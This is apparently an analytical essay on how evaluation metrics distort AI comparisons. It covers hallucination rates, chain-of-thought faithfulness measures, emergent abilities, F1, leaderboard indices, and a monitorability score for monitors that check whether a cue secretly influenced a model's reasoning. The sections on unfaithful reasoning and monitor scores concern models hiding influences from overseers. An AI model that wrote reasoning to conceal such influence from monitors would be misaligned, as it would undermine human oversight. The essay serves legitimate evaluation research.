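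But Letta also answers many more queries correctly. In the setting where patients discuss only their own health, average accuracy is 51% for Letta and 34% for ReMem. If the hallucination rates belong to that setting, Letta gives confident wrong answers to 39% of all queries and ReMem to 40%. The paper also reports accuracy in a noisier setting, which mixes in general health questions and conversations about relatives. With those accuracies, the shares would be 47% for Letta and 40% for ReMem. The paper gives only one set of hallucination rates, so the two systems could be about equally risky or Letta could be somewhat worse, but in both cases the gap is much smaller than 20 points.

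### Does the written reasoning affect the answer?

A denominator can depend on the model's behaviour even when every question counts. The clearest case comes from research on chain-of-thought reasoning, the text that a language model writes before it answers. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. (The monitorability score, which concerns whether a reader can detect misbehaviour from such text, combines conditional rates too.)

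In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues measured faithfulness by giving models the same multiple-choice questions with and without written reasoning and counting how often the answer stayed the same. A model that gives the same answer either way may never have needed the reasoning, so they took a high count as a sign of unfaithfulness. They tested models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters. Plotted against model size, unfaithfulness formed a V, with its lowest point at 13 billion parameters. They concluded that models seem to reason faithfully on a given task only when they are capable enough but not too capable.

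Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment on the same eight benchmarks with 15 openly available models from three families. The Pythia DPO family produced a similar V-shaped curve, with its lowest point at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. In the Llama 2 family, unfaithfulness rose with size, starting from the smallest model, which has 7 billion parameters.

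A bias toward one answer option explains the left side of the V. On the benchmark TruthfulQA, the correct option in the original files is always A. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, scored 100% on it without reasoning, then 26% after Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options. The model was following another constant policy, choosing A whatever the question. Such a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, for a reason unrelated to faithfulness.

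Bentham and colleagues also knew from earlier work that language models tend to favour certain outputs even when the input is empty. To correct for this, they asked each question twice without reasoning, with the options in a different order the second time, and counted how often the model chose the same letter. They then divided Lanham's measure by this count:

$$U_{\text{normalised}} = \frac{\text{share of answers unchanged by reasoning}}{\text{share of letters unchanged by shuffling}}$$

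As intended, the correction sharply reduced measured unfaithfulness for the small models and made the V for Pythia much shallower. But the new measure followed accuracy closely. A straight-line fit against accuracy had an R² of 0.740 for the normalised measure, compared with 0.025 for the original. More accurate models now almost always appeared less faithful.

### Why the normalised measure follows accuracy

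A derivation with three idealised models shows where the link comes from. Each question has four options, and the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters.

| Model | Accuracy | Unchanged by reasoning | Same letter after shuffling | Normalised unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same letter | 25% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Picks a letter at random | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Always right | 100% | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |

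The model that always picks the same letter repeats it after every shuffle, so its denominator is 1. The perfect model repeats its letter only when a random shuffle leaves the correct answer in the same position, which happens a quarter of the time, so its denominator is 0.25. Both have a raw score of 1, but after division the single-letter model scores 1 and the perfect model scores 4. The random guesser's raw score and denominator are both 0.25, so it scores 1, the same as the single-letter model, whose accuracy is also at chance.

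Intermediate models fill in the line. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and falls back on its favourite letter for the rest. Its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, and it repeats its letter after a shuffle with probability *k*/4 + (1 − *k*). Adding the two gives 1.25 for any *k*, so

$$\text{same letter after shuffling} = 1.25 - \text{accuracy}$$

The denominator falls by one point for every point of accuracy, as the hallucination rate's denominator does. The raw score of such a model is always 1, so its normalised score depends only on accuracy. At 70% accuracy, the normalised score would be 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Real models don't follow this pattern exactly, but Bentham and colleagues did find that larger models repeat the same letter less often and the same answer more often.

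The original measure may have depended on accuracy despite its low R², because R² only detects linear relationships and the raw scores can be high at both ends of the accuracy range. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the smallest Pythia model kept its answer 99% of the time with 26% accuracy, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept its answer 91% of the time with 91% accuracy. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model was also at chance level but kept its answer only 31% of the time. The normalisation should bring the scores of the two Pythia models closer together and move Llama 2's score away from them.

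High accuracy can also create the link without any division, because a model that is right both with and without reasoning has given the same answer twice. Llama 2 70B was right on 93% of the ARC-Easy questions without reasoning and on 91% with it, so it must have kept its answer on at least 84% of them, however much it relied on the reasoning.

Bentham and colleagues tried another correction that shows this effect without any division. They ordered the answer options differently in the prompts with and without reasoning, then counted matching answers, so a stuck model matches only by chance. If a model that doesn't know an answer matches a quarter of the time, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which is also the formula for accuracy. The results on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, are close to this for most models.

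| Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Same answer despite different order |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia DPO 70M | 26% | 23% |
| Llama 2 7B | 54% | 52% |
| Llama 2 13B | 65% | 63% |
| Llama 2 70B | 77% | 75% |
| FLAN-T5 248M | 37% | 52% |

FLAN-T5 248M is an exception, probably because it tends to make the same mistake twice. Across all models and benchmarks, the R² with accuracy was 0.862, even higher than for the normalised measure. Bentham and colleagues preferred to present the normalised measure because the other version changes both the order of the options and the presence of reasoning.

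They are cautious about all versions of the measure. They reject the idea that a more accurate model must have less faithful reasoning, and they advise against using the rate of changed answers to assess faithfulness. They still maintain that the normalised measure is more accurate than the original, which is true for the small models, whose high scores came from a bias towards one letter. They suggest that a capable model may have learned the content of the reasoning steps during training and may use it without writing the steps down. An unchanged answer would then be compatible with faithful reasoning.

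The measure could still be right despite its correlation with accuracy. Strong models may need written reasoning less on easy questions, and some of what they write may have no effect on their answers. Testing whether this explains the correlation, or whether it comes from how the measure is calculated, requires a judgement of faithfulness that doesn't rely on changed answers.

### Checking against human judgement

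In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts read over 1,000 pieces of reasoning by four models and marked each as faithful or unfaithful. They counted reasoning as unfaithful if it justified an answer chosen beforehand or if its steps did not really connect to the question or the answer. Nobody can observe a model's true reasoning directly, so the experts relied on visible signs such as skipped steps, but their labels agreed well.

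More accurate models were not always more faithful. On a set of algebra problems, Qwen2.5-7B was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 75.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, but 26% of Qwen's reasoning was unfaithful and only 22% of Llama's was. Across all the data, however, by Shen and colleagues' counts, 52% of the reasoning behind wrong answers was unfaithful, compared with 23% of the reasoning behind right ones.

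*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) used these labels to test automatic measures of unfaithfulness. One measure, from the same line of tests as Lanham's, removes each reasoning step in turn and records how much the probability of the final answer changes, on the theory that faithful reasoning should affect the answer more. The paper scored each measure by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful example gets a higher unfaithfulness score than a randomly chosen faithful one, so guessing gives 0.5.

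Predicting unfaithful reasoning only from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696, and no measure of this kind did better. In the released data, 69% of the unfaithful reasoning accompanied wrong answers, a larger share than Shen and colleagues' own counts imply. A detector that only recognises mistakes can therefore appear to recognise unfaithfulness. It would score about 0.70 overall, but 0.5 when right and wrong answers are scored separately.

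So Angdembay and colleagues calculated the scores separately for right and wrong answers. Among right answers, the best measures scored 0.63 to 0.67. The step-removal measure reached that range only when they reversed its meaning; used as intended, it scored 0.333, much worse than guessing. They suggest that a model that has solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is missing, while a model justifying an answer after the fact may depend on every sentence. Among wrong answers, they could not distinguish any of these measures from chance. The samples were too small to rule out a weak effect, and the step-removal scores came from only two small open models.

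GPT-4o-mini did better when prompted to judge the reasoning. It saw the question and the reasoning but not the correct answer, and scored 0.782 overall, compared with 0.703 from using only whether the answer was wrong on the same examples. It scored 0.830 among right answers and 0.679 among wrong ones, so it detected something besides mistakes, but it was less reliable on wrong answers, where most of the unfaithful reasoning occurred.

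## How products and harmonic means create patterns

Evaluators often multiply rates so that a high rate can't make up for a low one. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful requests but passes only 20% of harmless ones. The product is 0.18. Raising the lower rate by ten points increases the product to 0.27, while raising the higher one by ten points increases it only to 0.20. The effect of changing one rate is proportional to the product of the others, so the lowest rate has the most influence.

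A part that is close to 1 for every model has almost no influence on the ranking, because multiplying by 1 changes nothing. Very different profiles can also get the same score. Rates of 0.9 and 0.4 give a product of 0.36, and so do rates of 0.6 and 0.6. (If the parts tend to offset each other, the product can even look constant, as it did for the five agents with similar bills.)

### Ten correct steps in a row

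Exact-match scoring gives credit only if the whole answer is right, so it multiplies even though nobody writes down a product. Suppose an answer takes L steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a mistake at one step doesn't make mistakes at other steps more likely. The whole answer is then right with probability

$$p^L$$

| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
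| 0.50 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 8% | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.80 | 33% | 11% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% |

Raising the per-step success rate from 0.50 to 0.70 barely changes the ten-step score, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 takes the score from 35% to 90%. One extra percentage point per step adds about 0.02 points to the ten-step score at a success rate of 0.50 and about 4 points at 0.90. Someone who saw only the ten-step scores might conclude that the models had suddenly learned the task.

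Small tests make the early progress even harder to see. At an accuracy of 0.50 per step, a model answers one in 1,024 ten-step questions correctly, so it will get none right on a 500-question test about 61% of the time. Its score is then zero, the same as that of a model that gets every step wrong.

The formula p^L assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, which is rarely true. If a model gets every step right on half the questions and 80% of steps right on the other half, its average success rate is 0.90. Its ten-step score is 55%, not the 35% the formula predicts, because its mistakes are concentrated in the hard questions. Differences in difficulty always raise the score above p^L, so the formula tends to predict early scores that are too low.

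### Emergent abilities

This arithmetic became central to a dispute about large language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. This worried safety researchers, since dangerous abilities might appear the same way.

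Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric caused most of these jumps. They tested models from the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens must change to make the answer right, the improvement was smooth. A larger test set showed that even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match.

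Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had identified there appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple choice grade. Multiple choice grade is 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. This is a threshold rather than a product, but it also hides gradual progress. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the grade from 0 to 1. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the predicted probability and the outcome, the jumps disappeared. They also chose metrics that made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly.

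But how steep a jump can multiplication produce? In their mathematical model, the loss per token falls as a power of model size, and accuracy is

$$p^L = e^{-L \times \text{loss}}$$

Accuracy is 1% when L × loss is 4.6 and 50% when it is 0.69, so the loss has to fall 6.6-fold between those two points, whatever the length of the answer. Longer answers delay the rise until models are larger, but they don't make it steeper on the usual logarithmic axis. If the loss halves with every tenfold increase in model size, going from 1% to 50% takes a more than 500-fold increase. For accuracy to rise that much between models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the loss would have to fall 6.6-fold while model size less than doubles. Multiplication could not fully explain such a jump, because the loss would have changed sharply too.

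In his reply, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei argues that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that giving partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary and unhelpful. He accepts that a smoother metric would be very valuable if it could predict exact-match scores, but says he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported a similar objection from the computer scientist Tianshi Li, who noted that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict which metric will jump or when. Wei also gives examples that the choice of metric does not explain. On a task of transliterating words into the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself had a large kink, and on another task several metrics that give partial credit rose sharply at the same model size.

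The arithmetic is consistent with a real gain in usefulness, since a person who needs ten correct steps is much better off with a 90% chance of getting them than with a 35% chance. But those two figures alone don't show that something changed abruptly inside the model.

Later evidence suggests that some abrupt changes happen anyway. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes that the claimed abilities "evaporate" under other metrics. It also objects to the BIG-Bench analysis, which counted a result as emergent only if its emergence score exceeded 100, meaning that the total change in performance was more than 100 times the typical change from one model size to the next. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites a finding by Du and colleagues that performance on certain tasks rises sharply once a model's pre-training loss falls below a threshold, even on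 continuous metrics.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, as small models train. These breaks occur over training time, so they don't show that abilities jump with model size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that metrics explain some but not all of the reported jumps.

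An exact-match curve can't show whether progress per step on a particular task is gradual or abrupt, because both can produce a steep rise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing exact match with a continuous score where possible, varying the prompts, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump.

### F1 and the share of positive items

F1 is a common score for systems that detect something, such as harmful requests. It combines precision, the share of the system's "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of positive items that it finds:

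$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and an imbalance between the two lowers it even more than it would lower a geometric mean. A precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5, a geometric mean of 0.3 and a harmonic mean of 0.18.

The level of F1 depends heavily on the dataset. Consider a constant policy that answers "yes" to every item, and let π be the share of items that are positive. The policy finds every positive item, so its recall is 1. A share π of its answers are right, so its precision is π. Putting these into the formula gives

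$$F1_{\text{always yes}} = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

The table compares this policy with a detector that catches 80% of positive items and correctly passes 80% of negative ones.

| Share of items that are positive | F1, always "yes" | F1, the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The detector separates positive from negative items equally well in every row, yet its F1 doubles from the top of the table to the bottom. When more than 75% of items are positive, answering "yes" to everything scores higher than the detector does. An F1 of 0.80 beats that strategy only if fewer than two-thirds of the items are positive, so the score means little without that share. *Safety, or Just Capability?* warned about a program that labels every agent run "unsafe". On a test where half the runs are unsafe, that program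 would get an F1 of 0.67.

A trend can arise in the same way. If an evaluator collects new test items every month and the share of harmful ones grows, F1 will rise even if the detector stays the same.

Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, gives an example with two classes, x and y. The classifier recognises 10 of 15 items in class y and wrongly assigns 10 of 25 items in class x to y, so its F1 on class y is 0.57. If class y becomes twice as common and the classifier's error rates stay the same, that F1 rises to 0.67.

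When classes are unequal in size, researchers often report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. Opitz found that papers commonly justify this choice by saying only that their labels are imbalanced. Macro F1 limits the constant policy's score. On a dataset with 90% positive items, that policy gets 0.95 on one class and 0 on the other, for an average of 0.47. But macro F1 still changes with the share of each class.

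Macro recall, the average of the recall for each class, does not change with the class balance. With two classes, it is 0.5 for the constant policy and 0.80 for the detector in every row of the table. Reweighting the items so that both classes count equally before calculating F1 also removes the effect of class balance. The constant policy then gets 0.67 on any dataset, and the detector gets 0.80.

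Dependence on the base rate can be useful. If 10% of real requests are harmful, only 31% of the detector's alarms will be right, and someone who has to check the alarms needs to know that. Plain F1 reflects this high share of false alarms if the test set has the same share of harmful requests as real use, but a reweighted score hides it.

Two formulas share the name macro F1. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, while the other averages precision and recall across classes and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, showed that the results can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. For example, suppose a filter receives 990 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones, and flags all the harmful requests along with 980 of the harmless ones. It classifies 20 of the 1,000 requests correctly, and scores 0.02 under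 the first formula and 0.51 under the second.

### The monitorability score

A more elaborate product metric measures whether someone who reads a model's chain of thought can tell that something in the prompt changed the model's answer. The evaluator asks the model the same question many times, with and without a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B, which is wrong. A monitor, usually another language model, then reads the reasoning and flags it if the cue seems to have influenced the answer.

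The g-mean² score comes from Guan and colleagues (2025). It is named after the G-mean, which *The Dutch Draw* traces to Kubat and colleagues (1998). Squaring removes the square root and leaves the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. *OwlSight* (2026), which presents a monitor for written reasoning, uses this product.

For cues, the true positive rate is harder to calculate. A model that answers B after the remark about the professor might have answered B anyway, and nobody can tell which B answers the cue caused. The score therefore works with shares. Let p₀ be the share of answers that match the cue when it is absent, and p₁ the share when it is present. The share of matching answers attributable to the cue is at least

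$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

Let f be the flag rate, meaning the share of matching answers that the monitor flags when the cue is present. The full score is

$$g\text{-mean}^2 = \min\left(1,\ \frac{f}{R}\right) \times \sqrt{TNR_{\text{cue}} \times TNR_{\text{no cue}}}$$

The first part is the flag rate divided by the attributable share, capped at 1. The two true negative rates are the shares of cases that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. One covers answers that don't match the cue even though it was present, and the other covers all answers given without the cue.

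The division makes the first part depend on how strongly the cue affects the model. Throughout the next table, the monitor flags 20% of matching answers, and 24% of answers match without the cue.

| Matching answers with the cue, per 100 | Attributable to the cue | Flagged | First part of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 16 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 36 | 12 | 0.33 |
| 90 | 66 | 18 | 0.27 |

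The first model gets a perfect score and the last gets 0.27, although their flag rates are the same. The last model's low score is justified because the cue changed at least 66 of its answers and the monitor flagged only 18, so the monitor must have missed most of them. The first model's perfect score is harder to justify because it assumes that the six flags fell on exactly the six answers that the cue changed, when they could equally have fallen on the other 24.

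Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, proved that the first part is an upper bound on the share of cue-caused answers that the monitor detects. They also derived a lower bound, which a research note by Guan and colleagues reached independently. It assumes that as many flags as possible fell on answers the cue did not cause:

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{f + R - 1}{R}\right)$$

The true detection rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1 for the first model in the table, and from 0 to 0.27 for the last. The range narrows when a model almost never gives the cued answer on its own, and if p₀ is 0, both bounds equal the flag rate.

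The bounds can also move in opposite directions. If the flag rate stays at 50% while the attributable share falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the upper bound rises from 0.63 to 0.83 and the lower bound falls from 0.38 to 0.17. Fu and colleagues saw this when they trained models to describe the influence of cues in their reasoning. On one set of logic problems, training raised a small Qwen model's score by 12.45 points under the upper bound and lowered it by 6.22 points under the lower bound. In general, both versions of the score improved with training, which is better evidence than a rise in only one.

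### Which part decides the ranking

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) reports the parts of its score separately. It asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. A note in the prompt said the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. A monitor read the models' reasoning with all numbers hidden and judged whether the note had influenced the estimate. Recent GPT, Gemini and Qwen models had the highest scores, and recent Claude and Kimi models had the lowest.

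Both true negative rates were at or near 1 for every model, so the first part mostly decided the ranking. False alarms were so rare that they hardly affected the score, although it appears to balance avoiding them against catching influence. Fu and colleagues likewise found that the true negative rate without the cue varied little between versions of their models, and left it out. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) uses only the capped first part. This is simpler, but it gives a perfect score to a monitor that flags everything. Including the true negative rates would reduce that score to 0.

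The first part has two components, the flag rate and the attributable share. In the giraffe test, half of all estimates count as landing on the good side without the note, because Betley and colleagues average over both directions of the bet. If 60% land there with the note, the attributable share is 17%, and the monitor has to flag only 17% of the estimates on the good side for a full score. If 100% land there, it has to flag 50%. A slightly biased model can therefore score as well as a strongly biased one with a third as many flags per estimate.

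The attributable share also depends on which estimates the note is assumed to affect. The simple difference p₁ − p₀ is correct if the note affects only estimates that would otherwise have landed on the bad side. Betley and colleagues consider this implausible, so their main analysis assumes the note can affect any estimate, including one that would have landed on the good side anyway. This doubles the attributable share. If 75% of estimates land on the good side and the monitor flags 30% of those, the first part is 0.90 under the simple assumption and 0.45 under the other. The ranking of models broadly matched their separate analysis of what the models disclosed, which is somewhat reassuring, although that analysis also depends on how biased each model was.

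### Undefined parts and very small effects

A true negative rate is undefined when there are no negative cases. With the cue present, this happens if the model follows the cue every time. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) sets the missing rate to 1, so the other true negative rate alone determines that half of the score.

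Under this rule, a single answer can change the score from 0 to 1. A crude monitor might flag every response to a prompt with the cue and no response to a prompt without it. Suppose the evaluator samples four answers with the cue, and the model never gives the cued answer without it. If three of the four answers follow the cue, the monitor wrongly flags the fourth, so its true negative rate with the cue is 0 and the score is 0. If all four follow the cue, there are no negatives from which to compute that rate, so the rule sets it to 1 and the score is 1.

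*OwlSight* gives no score to a group of cases that contains only one class. This avoids inventing a value, but applying the same rule to cues would drop the questions where the cue had its strongest effect. An evaluator who keeps those questions can report how many are missing a rate and whether the ranking changes without them.

Very small effects cause a different problem, because they put a number close to zero in the denominator. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, skip questions on which the cue had no positive effect, and report only test sets on which it raised the share of matching answers by more than 5 percentage points overall. This removes the most extreme cases, but the change from 24% to 30% would still pass. A minimum in percentage points also doesn't control the denominator directly. A rise of 6 points gives an attributable share of 100% if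 the model never gave the cued answer before, but only 7% if the rise was from 80% to 86%. Requiring an attributable share of at least one half would deal with both problems, but would discard more data.

Skipping questions without a positive effect can also mean that noise determines which questions are included. Xiong and colleagues drew only four answers per question with a hint. Suppose a model gives the cued answer 25% of the time whether or not the cue is present, and the evaluator draws four answers with the cue and four without. About a third of the questions will then show a positive effect by chance. The cap also distorts the score when it is averaged over questions. If the flag rate divided by the attributable share is 1.6 on one question and 0.4 on another, the average is 1.0, but capping the first value at 1 lowers it to 0.7.

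Lewis-Lim and colleagues reduce the selection problem by using 60% of the answers to choose the questions and the rest to calculate the score. Wang and colleagues compare versions of a model on the same questions, keeping only those where the cue had a positive effect on every version. But no filter can produce a score where there is no effect to detect. For one type of cue, one model that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested had no eligible questions and so has no score.

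They also published the size of each cue's effect, so readers can check why a score changed. They trained three models to write shorter reasoning. With the tightest limit, 512 tokens, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2 on medical questions with a misleading cue. For one of them, Qwen3-8B, the effect of one type of cue rose only from 0.33 to 0.39, and the effect of the other from 0.37 to 0.38. If the model gave the cued answer 10% of the time without the cue, the larger of these increases would lower the first part by about 4%. Meanwhile, the share of cued answers in which the monitor classified the model as having ignored the cue rose from 6% to 40%. Most of the fall in this model's score therefore came from the flag rate, not from the denominator.

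## How indices built from many scores create agreement and rankings

Most leaderboards add scores instead of multiplying them. Economists have long criticised indices that rank countries this way, and most of their objections also apply to rankings of AI models. A weighted average still looks safer than a product, because anyone can read the weights and a single low score can't reduce the total to zero.

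Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, separates indices that rest on theory from those that don't. National income is the first kind, since it adds up quantities of goods weighted by market prices. In the second kind, which the paper calls a "mashup index", the producer chooses both the parts and the weights, limited only by the data available. One example is the United Nations' Human Development Index (HDI), which combines life expectancy, education and income. AI leaderboards that average different benchmarks are mashup indices too, because no market determines how much a point on a coding test should count relative to a point on a safety test.

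### Stated weights and actual influence

Suppose an index gives equal weight to two benchmarks whose scores are uncorrelated across models. The scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on the first benchmark and 5 on the second. Their variances are 400 and 25, so the first accounts for 400/425, or 94%, of the variance of the index, and dropping the second would hardly change the ranking. In general, if the parts are uncorrelated, the share of part *i* is

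$$\frac{w_i^2\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2}$$

where *w* is a weight and σ a standard deviation. For the two benchmarks to have equal influence, their weights would have to be 0.2 and 0.8.

Equalising the standard deviations solves the problem only if the parts are uncorrelated. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who averages three standardised scores for each member of a faculty: publications, teaching and administration. Teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and publications correlate with neither. The squared correlation with the average is 0.66 for both teaching and administration, but 0.23 for publications. By this measure, teaching counts for almost three times as much as publications, although the dean gave them the same weight.

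Paruolo and colleagues measure a part's influence in real indices as the average fraction by which the index's variance would fall if that part were held fixed. If the part and the index are linearly related, this fraction equals their squared correlation. The researchers' results for the 2009 HDI cover 142 countries.

| Part of the HDI | Stated weight | Fall in variance if held fixed |
|---|---|---|
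| Life expectancy | 33% | 80% |
| Income per person | 33% | 84% |
| Adult literacy | 22% | 78% |
| School enrolment | 11% | 81% |

The falls add up to more than 100% because the parts overlap. School enrolment has a third of the weight of life expectancy but about the same influence. All four parts rank the countries in roughly the same order, so changing the weights makes little difference.

When the parts of an index are less alike, one part can have much more influence than its weight suggests. The Times Higher Education Supplement's 2008 university ranking gave the ratio of teachers to students a weight of 20% and employers' opinions a weight of 10%. Holding the ratio fixed would have reduced the variance of the overall scores by 21%, while holding employers' opinions fixed would have reduced it by 54%. In a sustainability index, two parts had equal weights, but the influence of one was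 about two-thirds and that of the other was less than a tenth, because some of the parts were negatively correlated.

The producer of an index cannot always fix this by choosing better weights. Paruolo and colleagues worked out the weights that would give each part its stated importance in five indices. In four of them, at least one weight had to be negative, which would penalise a country or university for doing well on that part.

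The Intelligence Index has a similar mismatch between weight and influence among its top models. It gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Claude Fable 5.1 is 9 points more accurate than Gemini 4 Carbon, which adds 0.9 points to its index score. Carbon's hallucination rate is 58 points lower, which adds 2.9 points to its score. For this pair, the hallucination rate matters about three times as much as accuracy, despite having half the weight. Over a wider range of models, accuracy would vary more and have more influence.

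If every model scores between 95% and 98% on a benchmark, the benchmark can't help anyone choose between them, so it should have little effect on the ranking, even if its weight is large. A weight of 50% on safety therefore doesn't mean that safety determines half of the ranking.

### Rankings that depend on who else is included

Evaluators often put benchmark scores on a common scale before averaging them. A popular method, min-max rescaling, uses the formula for the fraction of a gap recovered, with the worst model's score as the floor and the best model's score as the ceiling. On each benchmark, the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100.

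This makes each model's result depend on the other models in the comparison. The index in the next table is the plain average of two rescaled scores, calculated first for models A, B and C and then with model D added.

| Model | Coding | Safety | Index without D | Index with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | 81 | 81 |
| B | 60 | 56 | 75 | 90 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| D | 20 | 48 | | 25 |

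Adding model D moves B ahead of A, even though D comes last and the raw scores of A and B don't change. D's low coding score widens the range of coding scores from 20 points to 50, so A's ten-point lead in coding shrinks from 50 rescaled points to 20. The range of safety scores stays the same, so B keeps its full advantage there.

Min-max rescaling can also magnify noise. The OECD handbook on composite indicators warns that it widens the range of a measure whose values lie close together. On a test of 500 questions, a model with 97% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.76 points. If the worst model scores 96% and the best 98%, rescaling to a 0-to-100 scale increases that standard error to about 38 points.

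Standardising, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, makes the spreads equal. But the mean and standard deviation also depend on which models are present, so scores from different years aren't comparable unless the evaluator keeps using the original values. Standardising may also work badly when a few scores are extreme.

Fixed endpoints avoid the dependence on other models, but someone has to choose them, and the choice affects how much each test influences the index. Artificial Analysis divides AA-Briefcase ratings by 2,000, so a lead of 200 rating points becomes 10 points out of 100. Dividing by 1,000 would make it 20 points and double the test's influence without changing its stated weight.

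### What one part is worth in terms of another

The weights in an average determine how many points on one benchmark offset a point on another. In the Intelligence Index, FrontierCode 2.0 has three times the weight of GDP.pdf. A new version of a model could therefore gain 10 points in coding on FrontierCode 2.0 and lose 30 in document reasoning on GDP.pdf, and its index would stay the same. But a customer who uses the model to read contracts would see a serious decline.

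Ravallion complains that index producers rarely publish these exchange rates in units that people understand. Few people would knowingly accept the trade-off implicit in one poverty index, which gives preventing a child's death the same weight as relieving a household of the combined hardships of having a dirt floor, cooking with wood, and having no radio, television, telephone, bicycle or car.

Multiplying an index's parts can make the exchange rates between them stranger. In 2010 the HDI switched from an average to a geometric mean of its three parts, which made the value of an extra year of life depend on income. Ravallion calculated that in Zimbabwe, where income was extremely low, an extra year of life expectancy added as much to the index as about 50 cents of yearly income per person. In the richest countries, a year was worth almost $9,000. With its income unchanged, Zimbabwe would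 have needed a life expectancy of over 150 years to reach the country ranked just above it.

Members of the team behind the HDI replied that the index was never a complete measure of welfare, so its exchange rates don't express the value of life. Ravallion answers that readers still need to know the rates to judge whether the index measures what it is meant to measure. This seems right for AI leaderboards too, because developers can raise their position by trading one ability for another at the published rate, even though nobody thinks an index captures everything that matters about a model.

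If no gain should make up for a loss, neither an average nor a geometric mean is suitable. Solanke found one alternative among AI safety benchmarks, a lexicographic rule in which the most important component decides the order and the others only break ties. Under this rule, even a huge gain on the second component can't make up for a tiny loss on the first.

### Why two indices agree

Producers often defend an index by showing that a different version gives nearly the same results. Such agreement is easy to get. Suppose every benchmark score consists of a part that all benchmarks share and a part of its own, each with half of the variance. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.5. In an average of five, the shared part keeps its variance of 0.5, while the five separate parts mostly cancel and contribute only 0.1. Another average, of five *different* benchmarks, contains the same shared part.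 The correlation between the two averages is therefore 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. For averages of *k* benchmarks that all correlate at *r*, the formula is

$$r_{\text{averages}} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

| Correlation between single benchmarks | Averages of 5 | Averages of 10 | Averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The two averages in this example have no benchmark in common, yet their correlation is 0.83. Almost any other choice of benchmarks would have produced similar agreement, so the correlation can't show that either producer chose the right ones.

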